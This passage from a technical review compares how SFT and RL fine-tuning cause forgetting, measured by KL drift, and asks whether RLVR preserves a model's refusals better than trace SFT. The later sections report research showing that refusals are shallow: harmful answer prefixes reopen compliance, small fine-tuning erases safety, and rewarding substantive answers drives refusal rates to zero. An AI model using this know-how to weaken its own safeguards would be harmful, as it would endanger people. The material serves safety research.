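### One peak or two

Chen and colleagues explain the difference through the direction of KL. In this part of the argument, forward and reverse KL measure the gap between the model and an ideal target π*, not drift from the starting model. For SFT they write

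SFT loss = KL(π*‖π) + H(π*)

where H(π*) is the entropy of the target, a measure of its randomness that training cannot change. Minimizing the SFT loss therefore minimizes forward KL. For RL they take the version with a KL penalty, which maximizes the average reward minus β · KL(π‖π₀). The best possible model under that objective is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

where r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Maximizing the RL objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL, KL(π‖π*). Chen and colleagues set β to 0.05, so a right answer's weight grows by a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million, relative to a wrong one. In the four-answer example this target is practically identical to A 0.75 and B 0.25, so here the two groups' accounts agree.

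Under the usual interpretation of KL, SFT should forget less. Forward KL heavily penalizes a model that misses any part of the target, so it favors models that spread out to cover all of it. Reverse KL penalizes only what the model produces, so a model can settle on one part of the target and abandon the rest.

To find out when this intuition fails, Chen and colleagues ran simulations in which each output is a single number. The target distribution has an old peak at −3.0, which holds 75% of the probability and represents prior knowledge, and a new peak at 3.5, which holds 25% and represents the new task. SFT trains on points drawn from the new peak, while RL trains on points the model samples itself. Each run stops once the model's overlap with the new peak, on a scale from 0 to 1, has risen by 0.9, or after 1,000 steps. They measure forgetting as the drop in the model's overlap with the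 old peak.

In the first experiment, the model was a single bell curve near the old peak. It could reach the new peak only by moving or stretching, and it forgot a great deal with both methods. The overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 with SFT and 0.70 with RL, so RL did slightly worse.

Chen and colleagues then gave the model two bell curves, one near the old peak and a smaller one at 0.5. RL moved the smaller curve to the new peak and left the other largely intact. SFT stretched the smaller curve and drew probability away from the old peak, reducing the model's overlap with that peak by 0.12. SFT's learning rate in that run was 15 times RL's, but at RL's rate SFT did not reach the new peak at all. They argue that a pretrained language model, with its many kinds of behavior, resembles this two-curve case more than the first case.

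RL's advantage in the two-peak case also depends on how far the smaller curve has to move. The curve started 3 units from its destination. When Chen and colleagues increased that distance to between 4 and 6 units, RL began to forget too.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove versions of the two-peak results. Let b be the share of probability that the model gives to its old peak. If the peaks do not overlap, the SFT loss on new data contains the term

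ln(1 ÷ (1 − b))

which is 1.39 when b is 0.75, 0.69 when b is 0.5, and zero only when b is zero. Training on new data alone therefore drives the old behavior out completely, even if the model already represents both peaks perfectly. Reverse KL to the full target has its minimum where b equals the old peak's share of the target, so the old behavior keeps its place. The updates barely disturb the shape of the old peak either, and the disturbance shrinks exponentially as the peaks move apart.

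This result is less favorable to RL than it looks, because the target for reverse KL already contains the old behavior, while the SFT data contain only the new. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that when old samples are mixed into the SFT data, the model keeps the old behavior in the same proportion as in the data. They also find that TTT-Discover, a nearly on-policy method whose objective favors the highest-scoring answers, can collapse onto the better-rewarded peak if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is too weak.

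In RL, the KL penalty keeps the model's old behavior in the training target, but Lambert notes that many reasoning runs turn the penalty off. The Gaussian account then has no term protecting the old peak. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem does not need the penalty, and their runs forgot little without it, so their account fits modern reasoning training better.

Small batches weaken the protection further. A behavior the model produces 10% of the time will be missing from 59% of groups of five samples, and an update computed from such a group does not account for it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call this "old-mode starvation" and show that replaying old samples with suitable weights prevents it.

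### Prompts outside the training set

Theorem 5.2 covers one set of answers and one starting distribution, which in effect means a single prompt. It extends naturally to every prompt in the training set, but it does not constrain the model on any other prompt. Under the theorem, a model trained on math questions could stay as close as possible to its starting point on those questions and still change completely on requests for medical advice.

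A related gap in the Gaussian simulations is that they contain no prompts, so the old and new behaviors compete for the same probability, and one can become more likely only if the other becomes less likely. In a language model, the two behaviors usually occur on different prompts, and raising the probability of a math solution does not by itself lower the probability of a reply about cooking. Training on one affects the other only because both depend on the same parameters, and the simulations do not model that dependence.

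*TMS* (2026) proves a guarantee that does reach other prompts. For any test scored between 0 and 1,

change in average score ≤ average over the test prompts of √(2 · KL(π‖π₀))

The guarantee requires measuring the KL on the test prompts themselves, and it is weak unless drift is very small. A drift of 0.005 on every test prompt allows a change of up to 10 percentage points. Above 0.5, the bound exceeds 100 points and rules nothing out. Even the smallest possible drift in the four-answer example, 0.92, is above that threshold.

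Using the theorem to predict forgetting requires assuming that small drift on the training prompts means small drift elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues found a strong statistical link between drift on the new task and forgetting, but they say they can't explain the mechanism by which larger shifts disrupt prior knowledge.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the damage can spread unevenly. After SDPO training on mathematics, their model's score fell from 81.6% to 74.5% on logic puzzles and from 62.9% to 58.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while its scores on tool use rose slightly. GRPO left the logic and GPQA scores nearly unchanged, at 80.8% and 62.8%. Across the paper's experiments, tasks very similar to the training task and tasks very unlike it mostly improved, and the largest losses fell on tasks in between. A developer therefore could not tell which other abilities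 to check from a model's drift on math problems alone.

### Reasoning that the starting model rarely writes

On-policy training can reinforce only what the model samples, which keeps the model close to its starting point. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by computing the starting model's perplexity on the RL-trained model's solutions. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to each token. The values matched the low end of the range for the starting model's own solutions, so RL had mostly taught the model to write its most typical solutions more often. The paper concludes that the starting model's reasoning capacity still limits the trained model's.

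That conclusion is probably too strong as a general limit, since a language model gives nearly every text some probability. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) points out that training can raise a solution from negligible probability to one that shows up in ordinary sampling. But the model must first find the solution, because a 0-or-1 reward provides no signal when every attempt fails. If a model writes a certain kind of solution once in 1,000 attempts, a group of five attempts, as in Chen and colleagues' runs, has a 0.5% chance of containing one. A group of 64, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' runs, has about a 6% chance.

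Chen and colleagues' simulations make this search easier than it is in practice. A reverse-KL update uses the target's probability at each sampled point, so even a sample that misses the target shows which direction would be better. A program that checks a final answer provides no such information about direction, so RLVR may be even less able to reach a distant target than the simulations suggest.

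RL's theoretical advantage also shrinks when the starting model rarely produces a correct solution, because even the nearest solution is then far away. The smallest possible drift is −ln p(S), which is 0.92 for a model that starts out right 40% of the time, 4.6 for one that is right 1% of the time, and 6.9 for one that is right 0.1% of the time. The last figure equals the drift from copying the unusual teacher in the four-answer example.

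Long reasoning raises a further difficulty. Suppose a chat model works through a problem at length in 2% of its attempts and is right in 80% of those, while its short attempts are right 30% of the time, so it is right 31% of the time overall. Under Lemma 5.1, the closest model that is always right keeps only the right answers. Only about 5% of those come with long working, so that model would still answer briefly 95% of the time. No real model can do this, because it cannot predict which of its short attempts will succeed. It can learn that long attempts do better, since they score 49 points above its average while short ones score one point below, so RL will favor long working.

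A model that came to always work at length would have drifted by at least ln 50, or 3.9, compared with the 1.2 that the lemma gives for a model with a 31% success rate. The theorem allows for this in principle, since it covers only models in the family Π, but the closest model in that family may be far from the starting model. A chat model that becomes a reasoning model through RL has to change how it answers almost every question, and the theory does not guarantee that this change will be small.

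RL may also reinforce flawed reasoning in place of correct reasoning, because flawed reasoning that sometimes reaches the right answer also earns rewards. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives an example in which RLVR provably ends at a poor solution if the starting model takes the correct step too rarely.

Trace SFT avoids the search, because the teacher's long solutions are in the data from the start. But training on those solutions makes the model drift, and the drift adds up over the tokens of an answer. If the teacher and student differ by an average of only 0.01 nats per token, the difference over a 2,000-token solution is 20 nats. That is far more than any figure in the four-answer example, although RL's drift also accumulates over long answers.

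The argument that RL changes a model little is strongest when the model already reasons at length some of the time, because RL then has plenty to reinforce. A model that almost never does so may need to be trained on examples first. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that pipelines that use SFT or distillation to add knowledge, and then RLVR to choose among the model's answers, typically beat GRPO alone. Developers who want the strongest reasoning thus have a reason to begin with SFT or distillation, which, on this theory, move a model furthest from its starting point.

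## Whether distance from the starting model predicts forgetting

The theory gives a reason for RL to end up close to its starting model on the training prompts. It does not explain why staying close there should protect other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues fill the gap with an empirical claim that they call a forgetting law:

forgetting is a function of E[KL(π₀‖π)], averaged over prompts from the new task

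Here π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one, so the law concerns forward KL. It applies to both SFT and RL, so two models that have drifted equally far on the new task should have forgotten equally much, whichever method trained them. Earlier researchers had linked forgetting to drift on the old tasks, but a language model has too many old tasks to check them all. Measuring drift on the new task requires only the training prompts and a copy of the starting model. If the law held for refusals, a developer could track this drift during math training to tell how much safety the model was losing.

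### A test with handwritten digits

Testing the law takes hundreds of training runs, too many to do with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small substitute task called ParityMNIST. The network receives an image of a handwritten digit and outputs a digit, which counts as correct if it has the same parity as the one in the image. An image of a 6 has five correct answers, much as a math problem can have many correct solutions.

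They pretrained a three-layer network on 500 of these images and 500 pictures of clothing. They then trained it further only on digits and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. One version of SFT labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labeled even digits 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5. RL rewarded any answer of the right parity. They used 15 learning rates and saved checkpoints during training, which gave about 500 models per method.

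The choice of labels affects drift even when accuracy is the same. Suppose any even digit is a correct answer to a 6, and the starting network gives each of the five even digits equal probability. If SFT teaches it to answer 0 and leaves 1% on each of the other even digits, forward KL is 2.1. If SFT teaches it to answer 0 or 4 equally often and leaves 1% on each of the others, forward KL is 1.4. A network that keeps its original probabilities is just as accurate and has a forward KL of 0.

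When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against forward KL, the RL and SFT models fell on one curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In their language-model experiments, a quadratic fit accounted for 71%, and they attribute the difference to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

A higher learning rate or longer training increases both drift and forgetting, so a high R² is limited evidence that one causes the other. The two SFT labelings reached different trade-offs between new and old accuracy but still lay on the same curve of forgetting against KL, which is stronger evidence.

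### Labels chosen to minimize drift

In the strongest test, Shenfeld and colleagues changed the drift deliberately. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels closest to the starting network's own predictions, which they call the oracle distribution, and ran SFT on labels drawn from it. This distribution keeps the network's relative preferences among the correct digits and removes the wrong ones, as in their lemma on rejection sampling. The lemma uses reverse KL and the law uses forward KL, but for any given success rate the same distribution is closest in both directions.

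SFT on the oracle labels forgot less than RL, while ordinary SFT forgot more, so the training algorithm alone cannot explain the difference. Forgetting depended on the distribution that the network learned. SFT on an RL-trained network's outputs matched RL on both tasks, which supports the same conclusion.

The oracle labels had an advantage that is hard to reproduce elsewhere. The network was pretrained on digit labels drawn at random from those of the right parity, so SFT on the oracle labels probably resembled a continuation of pretraining. The nearest equivalent in a language model is Self-SFT, which caused a lot of forgetting. It also moved the model far from its starting point. Chen and colleagues measured the smaller Llama model's forward KL on MMLU as 39.3 after Self-SFT and 4.1 after GRPO, so the forgetting is consistent with the law that distance from the starting model predicts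 forgetting.

### Rival predictors

Shenfeld and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to other measures of change in the digit network:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
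| Squared (L2) distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outputs. Changes in weights and activations predicted forgetting much less well than KL did. Large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. Even the measure that weighted each parameter by its importance, using data from the old task, scored only 0.58. The evidence for preferring forward KL to reverse KL is much weaker, since their scores differ by 0.03.

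### Which weights RL changes

A rival explanation for RL's low forgetting is that it changes few weights. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trace the idea to Mukherjee and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that RL changes only 5–30% of a model's parameters. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that RL also changed fewer weights than SFT in released models. The share of stored weights left unchanged ranged from 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT and from 36% to 92% after RL. For Qwen3-14B-Base trained on math, it was 18.8% after SFT and 68.3% after GRPO.

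Much of this pattern comes from how computers store the weights. Training commonly uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.1 must move by about 0.0004 before its stored value changes. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003, at which a change that large takes roughly 130 steps in the same direction. They found that about 99% of parameters received a nonzero gradient at each step, while about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same.

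When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically but the updates were no longer sparse, so sparsity cannot be what protects old abilities. Small updates might still help, and RL generally needs a lower learning rate than SFT. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005.

Which weights change may matter more than how many. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained with RL from the same starting model on different data. The runs changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 0.58 compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. RL tended to avoid the weights that contribute most to the strongest directions of each weight matrix, whereas SFT changed them. When Zhu and colleagues restricted RL to the weights it usually avoids, both accuracy and forward KL were worse. They did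 not test whether the weights RL tends to change affect refusal of harmful requests.

### A weaker fit in language models

Chen and colleagues tested the law on their two smallest models and found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting, which gives an R² of 0.27 for a straight-line fit. For each run, they estimated KL from 100 examples of the new task. "Drop" is again the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points.

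| Model and new task | Self-SFT KL | Self-SFT drop | SFT KL | SFT drop | GRPO KL | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
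| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO has the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every row, as the law predicts. But in four of the six rows, the SFT variant with the larger KL forgot less. No fixed KL threshold predicts forgetting across tasks either. Llama had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing elsewhere, while Qwen had a KL of only 3.0 after Self-SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points.

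The overall correlation of 0.52 is partly a result of pooling the three tasks, because KL on Countdown is on a different scale from KL on the other two. Within each task, the same figures give correlations of 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Each of these correlations rests on only six runs and comes mostly from the gap between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT. The law therefore separates RL from SFT well but is little help in predicting which kind of SFT is safer.

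*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the law without RL, using several variants of fine-tuning to train chat models on either invented news stories or biomedical texts. On the news stories, the four correlations between per-token KL and forgetting ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. On the biomedical texts, three of the four were negative, the lowest −0.55. Each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. None of the eight does, so the study doesn't settle whether the law holds.

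*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* reports an exception, in which the RL model had a larger KL from the starting model than the SFT model did, yet kept more of its old abilities. The paper measured KL on the old tasks, where one would expect KL to predict forgetting best. However, the RL model was trained from the SFT model, so the two are not independent.

One reason for such exceptions is that KL counts every change in wording, including harmless ones. If a model opens 90% of its answers with "Sure" and 10% with "Okay", and training reverses those proportions, forward KL is about 1.8. In the earlier example, a fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 80% gave a forward KL of only 0.18.

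### How answer length inflates KL

The difference in scale between tasks probably comes partly from answer length, because drift adds up over tokens. Figures from tasks with short answers therefore can't be compared with figures from tasks with long ones, and a chat model's KL on its own outputs can't be compared with a reasoning model's.

Averaging per token removes this effect but can hide a change that occurs at only a few tokens. If the KL is 2 nats at the first token and zero at the next 499, the average is 0.004, even if the first token now begins an answer instead of a refusal.

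Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, include answer length in a bound on forgetting. For a score between 0 and 1 on an old task,

change in average score ≤ √(H ÷ 2 · average KL per token)

where H is the maximum answer length and the KL is measured on the old task's prompts, with answers from the earlier model. At 0.001 nats per token, the score can change by at most 32 points if answers stop at 200 tokens. At 2,000 tokens the limit is 100 points, which is no guarantee at all. The bound also works in only one direction, since it limits the damage when KL is small but does not imply damage when KL is large.

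### Drift on math prompts and drift on harmful prompts

Like the guarantee in *TMS*, this bound holds only for KL measured on the old task's prompts, but the forgetting law uses KL measured on the new task's prompts. Luo and colleagues argue that the new task's prompts can replace the old task's only when the two are sufficiently similar, and math questions have little in common with requests for help with a weapon.

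Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that accepts images, on five recent tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table shows average accuracy on the five tasks, first just after the model learned each one and then at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a later RL algorithm similar to GRPO, and CPO is their own method.

| Method | Just after learning | At the end | Loss |
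|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

RL forgot less than SFT but still forgot a lot. The KL penalty limits drift only on the training prompts. It helped in this run, but Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit across three model sizes. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that removing the penalty made little difference.

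CPO instead discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It greatly reduced forgetting and kept KL on the earlier tasks' prompts well below GSPO's. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped, with a final accuracy of 56.2%. Drift on the old prompts was therefore associated with forgetting in these runs, though CPO changed both at once.

Even a small drift from the starting model could weaken refusals if it occurred on harmful prompts. The smallest KL that Chen and colleagues measured is 0.4, for Qwen trained on MMLU with GRPO. If a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests drifted that far on those requests, its refusal rate could fall to about 64%, or it could stay the same if only the wording of the refusals changed. The size of the KL doesn't show which would happen, and because it was measured on exam questions, it doesn't show how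 far the model moved on harmful requests.

Refusals may also be more fragile than the average ability, because models learn them in post-training. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly damaged skills that the models had acquired after pretraining. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned the news stories, it lost 14.9 points on instruction following and 25.4 on math, both of which had improved greatly during post-training. Its score on GPQA, which had hardly improved during post-training, fell by less than two points. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. The gain and the loss are both calculated from the chat model's score, which raises the correlation somewhat. None of the seven benchmarks tests refusals.

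The practical argument for using the new task's prompts is much weaker for refusals than for abilities in general, because nobody can list every old task but developers already have sets of harmful prompts. They can measure forward KL on these prompts by having the starting model answer them once, then calculating at intervals during training the probability the current model assigns to those answers. They can also have the current model answer the same prompts to measure its harmful-response rate directly.

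## What the argument predicts for refusals

The case for expecting RL to preserve refusals better than trace SFT rests on four premises:

1. For the same gain on a new task, on-policy RL moves a model less far from its starting point than SFT does.
2. A model that has moved less has forgotten less.
3. Models forget how to refuse in the same way as they forget other abilities.
4. RLVR, as developers use it to teach reasoning, resembles the RL in the experiments closely enough for the rest to apply.

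Together they give a testable prediction. Take one safety-trained starting model, train one copy with RLVR and another with trace SFT, and compare the two when they have improved equally on the new task. Then

rise in harmful-response rate after RLVR < rise in harmful-response rate after trace SFT

The prediction only ranks the two methods. If trace SFT raised the rate from 2% to 40% and RLVR raised it from 2% to 20%, the prediction would be correct and the RLVR model would still be unsafe.

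RL clearly causes less drift than SFT in small language models. The link between drift and forgetting is weaker, since forward KL separated RL from SFT but often misranked two kinds of SFT. It is also uncertain how closely the experiments resemble real reasoning training, because the runs were short and Shenfeld and colleagues did not study RL algorithms that learn from off-policy samples. When developers run SFT on reasoning traces before RL, the argument covers only the RL stage, not any refusals the model already lost during SFT.

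### Results that would refute the prediction

The prediction fails if RLVR raises the harmful-response rate at least as much as trace SFT does, at matched gain and from the same starting model, across several models and settings. With 330 harmful prompts and rates near 10%, two models' rates need to differ by about five percentage points before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation.

The pattern of a failure would also show which premise is wrong:

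| Result at matched gain | Premise it contradicts |
|---|---|
| RLVR drifts as far as trace SFT on the new task | RL moves a model less |
| RLVR drifts less but loses more of the old abilities | Less drift means less forgetting |
| RLVR drifts less and keeps more old abilities, but loses more refusals | Models forget refusals as they forget other abilities |
| RLVR keeps more refusals in short experiments but not in full reasoning training | Reasoning RL resembles the experiments |

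Testing the ranking requires training copies of the same model with RLVR and with trace SFT, then comparing their safety at equal task gains. A drop in safety after RLVR does not by itself refute the ranking.

The harmful-response rate can mislead in both directions. A model so damaged by SFT that it answers everything with arithmetic will look safe. A model that reasons better may give more useful answers to the harmful requests it accepts, so a classifier that ignores vague answers will count more of them as harmful, even if the model refuses as often as before. A fair test therefore counts refusals separately and checks that both models still answer ordinary requests sensibly.

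A correct prediction would not prove the premises either. Trace SFT could do worse simply because the teacher was less safe than the student and the student learned its behavior.

### How much depends on the first few words

The weakest premise is that models forget refusals as they forget other abilities, because refusing may be an unusually shallow behavior. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which have had no safety training, to begin each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", Llama's harmful-response rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% and Gemma's from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model can already continue a refusal, so safety training can succeed by teaching it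 little more than how to start one.

When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time. Qi, Panda and colleagues also compared chat and base models token by token along harmful answers, and found most of the KL divergence in the first few tokens. This is partly because RLHF trains on the model's own samples. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never samples continuations of harmful openings, so training rarely corrects them.

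If refusals depend on the opening, later training can damage them most by changing the opening. Trace SFT pushes hardest on tokens to which the student gives low probability, and a teacher's habitual first word, like the "Okay" in the prime-number example, is often one of them. RLVR mostly reinforces openings that the model already uses. This is an inference from how the two updates work, but it is a more specific reason than overall drift to expect RLVR to preserve refusals.

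Qi, Panda and colleagues tested a version of this idea with SFT. They changed the loss so that the update for a token shrinks once its probability rises far above what the starting model gave it, and they applied this limit far more strictly to the first five tokens than to the rest. The table shows harmful-response rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose rate was 1.5% before fine-tuning.

| Training data | Ordinary SFT | SFT with the first five tokens protected |
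|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K math problems | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |

The summaries, queries and math problems contain no harmful requests, so the limit acted only on harmless prompts, yet it preserved refusals on harmful ones. This is good evidence that small drift on training prompts can protect refusals, at least when the limit covers the right tokens. The limit somewhat reduced learning on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 25.5% to 37.4% with it and to 41.7% without it. The harmless-data results for Gemma's chat model don't provide such evidence, because its rate stayed below 3% even with ordinary SFT.

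RLVR does not specifically limit changes to opening tokens, and a chat model that learns to reason at length may change its openings a great deal. In a reasoning model, the tokens that determine whether it refuses may also come after the opening. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked an internal refusal signal in several reasoning models with incomplete safety training. The signal stayed about as strong during the reasoning as in well-aligned chat models, then dropped sharply in the last steps before the answer. If this pattern is general, preserving the first words of the output will not be enough to preserve refusals.

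Shallowness also depends on the safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged preference training with the standard form on how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0 with the staged form and 3.3 with the standard one. Two starting models that refuse equally often can therefore differ in how easily later training undoes their refusals.

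### Reasons refusals could be more fragile than knowledge

Researchers disagree about whether losing refusals is ordinary forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats it that way and applies methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on new tasks without losing old ones. *RefusalGuard* instead traces lost refusals to the disruption of a particular internal structure. This disruption is greatest in the middle and late layers.

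Fine-tuning also seems to erode refusals faster than general knowledge. Guo and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of science questions by SFT, then trained it on 100 Alpaca examples. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. In their safety experiment, the same amount of Alpaca training raised the harmful-response rate by 69 points. With 5,000 examples the rate was slightly lower, at 71.2%, but MMLU accuracy was 28.0%, about half what it had been after 100 examples.

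One proposed cause is the size of the pretraining data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that chat models return quickly to their pretraining behavior after training in the opposite direction, for example on unsafe answers after safe ones. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this as an elastic pull toward each dataset in proportion to its size, and there is far more pretraining text than safety data. Knowledge comes mostly from pretraining and refusals do not, so the pull would work against refusals in particular. However, these experiments do not show how strongly mathematics training would cause a return to pretraining behavior, because it does not push toward unsafe answers.

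Another proposed cause is geometric. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, define alignment loss as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal answers to safety-related prompts. If the starting model already gives ideal answers, this loss equals forward KL measured on those prompts, whatever happens on the training prompts. For a small change Δθ in the parameters,

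alignment loss ≈ ½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, here computed on the safety prompts. They argue that F is large in only a few directions, so training on an unrelated task should begin by missing them almost entirely. But the curvature of the new task's loss can bend later updates toward those directions. Under their conditions, movement along the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time, t², and the loss grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training. If the loss followed that curve exactly, doubling the training time would multiply it by sixteen.

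Much of the analysis should carry over to RL because it concerns gradient descent on a smooth loss. It implies that short experiments could be misleading, since a model that loses almost no refusals after one pass through the data might lose many after a hundred.

### Reasons refusals could be less fragile

The mathematics data contains no harmful prompts, so the model practices neither refusing them nor complying with them. A chat model also rarely refuses a mathematics problem, so training seldom has to replace a refusal with an answer. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training a model to answer harmless prompts it had at first refused could substantially weaken its refusals of harmful ones, while ordinary harmless data did much less damage. On this evidence, mathematics should be among the safer subjects to train on, whichever method a developer uses.

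A firm refusal can also weaken considerably before the model starts complying. Suppose that training divides a model's odds of refusing a prompt by 20. A refusal rate of 90% would fall to 31%, but a rate of 99.99% would fall only to 99.8%. Knowledge is often easier to lose, since a model may give the right answer to an exam question only slightly more probability than a wrong one. Firm refusals could therefore survive drift that lowers MMLU scores, while hesitant ones disappear.

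Refusals that seem lost can often be recovered, as Guo and colleagues' restoration tests showed. In another test, they used a version of Llama with additional safety training, which gave harmful responses 59.6% of the time after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Forcing it to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate to 2.1% without further training. Until the refusals are restored, though, the model still gives harmful answers.

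These considerations weaken the premise, but RLVR could still preserve refusals better than trace SFT even if refusals and knowledge fade at different rates. It is enough that both methods damage refusals more the further they move the model on harmful prompts, and that RLVR moves it less on those prompts. However, because refusals are fragile, a steady MMLU score does not show that they are intact, as is often assumed.

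### Theorems about reward and safety

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct argument, with theorems about how RLVR changes a model's safety. The theorems do not depend on the paper's model comparisons, in which harmful answers increased after SFT but not after RLVR.

In this argument, an answer is assumed to follow one of a finite number of token paths, which are general patterns a response can take. For a given prompt, each path r has a fixed chance g(r) of success and a fixed chance s(r) of being safe. Training changes only how often the model takes each path. This is a strong simplification, because real training can also change what happens along a path.

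Training maximizes the same KL-penalized reward as in Chen and colleagues' account, with β as the KL weight. The first theorem gives the same best possible model, with paths in place of answers:

p*(r) = p₀(r) · exp(g(r) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here p₀(r) is the starting model's probability of taking path r, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Cho and colleagues prove the theorem by rewriting the objective for any distribution q as β · ln Z − β · KL(q‖p*), which is largest when q equals p*.

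Write w(r) for exp(g(r) ÷ β). The safety rate of the new model is the starting model's average of s · w divided by its average of w, which leads to the second theorem:

change in safety rate = Cov(s, w) ÷ E[w]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when safe paths tend to succeed more often and negative when they tend to succeed less often. Cho and colleagues state the theorem as an upper bound on the size of the change, but they prove an equality, so the formula also gives the direction of the change, and safety falls if RLVR rewards the less safe paths.

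Two results follow. If success and safety are statistically independent across paths, the covariance is zero and the safety rate does not change at all. If they are not independent, the change is still limited:

|change in safety rate| ≤ √χ²

where χ² is the starting model's average of (p*(r) ÷ p₀(r) − 1)². This chi-squared divergence is another measure of how far two distributions lie apart, and it grows quickly when training makes a rare path common.

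### A prompt the model refuses nine times in ten

Suppose the starting model refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.9 and gives a substantive answer with probability 0.1. Only the refusal is safe. The reward is 1 for any substantive answer and 0 for a refusal, as with a checker that looks only for a finished answer.

With β = 1, the refusal keeps its weight of 0.9, and the answer's weight becomes 0.1 · e, or 0.272. The new probability of refusing is 0.9 ÷ 1.172, or 0.77. With β = 0.1, the answer's weight is 0.1 · e¹⁰, or about 2,203, and the model almost never refuses.

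| KL weight β | Probability of refusing | Actual change | Chi-squared limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.90 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.77 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.35 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | −0.90 | 3.0 |

The covariance formula reproduces the actual change in every row. The chi-squared limit is always more than three times the actual change, and it exceeds 1 once the refusal rate drops below 0.6. A limit above 1 is uninformative because no rate can change by more than 1.

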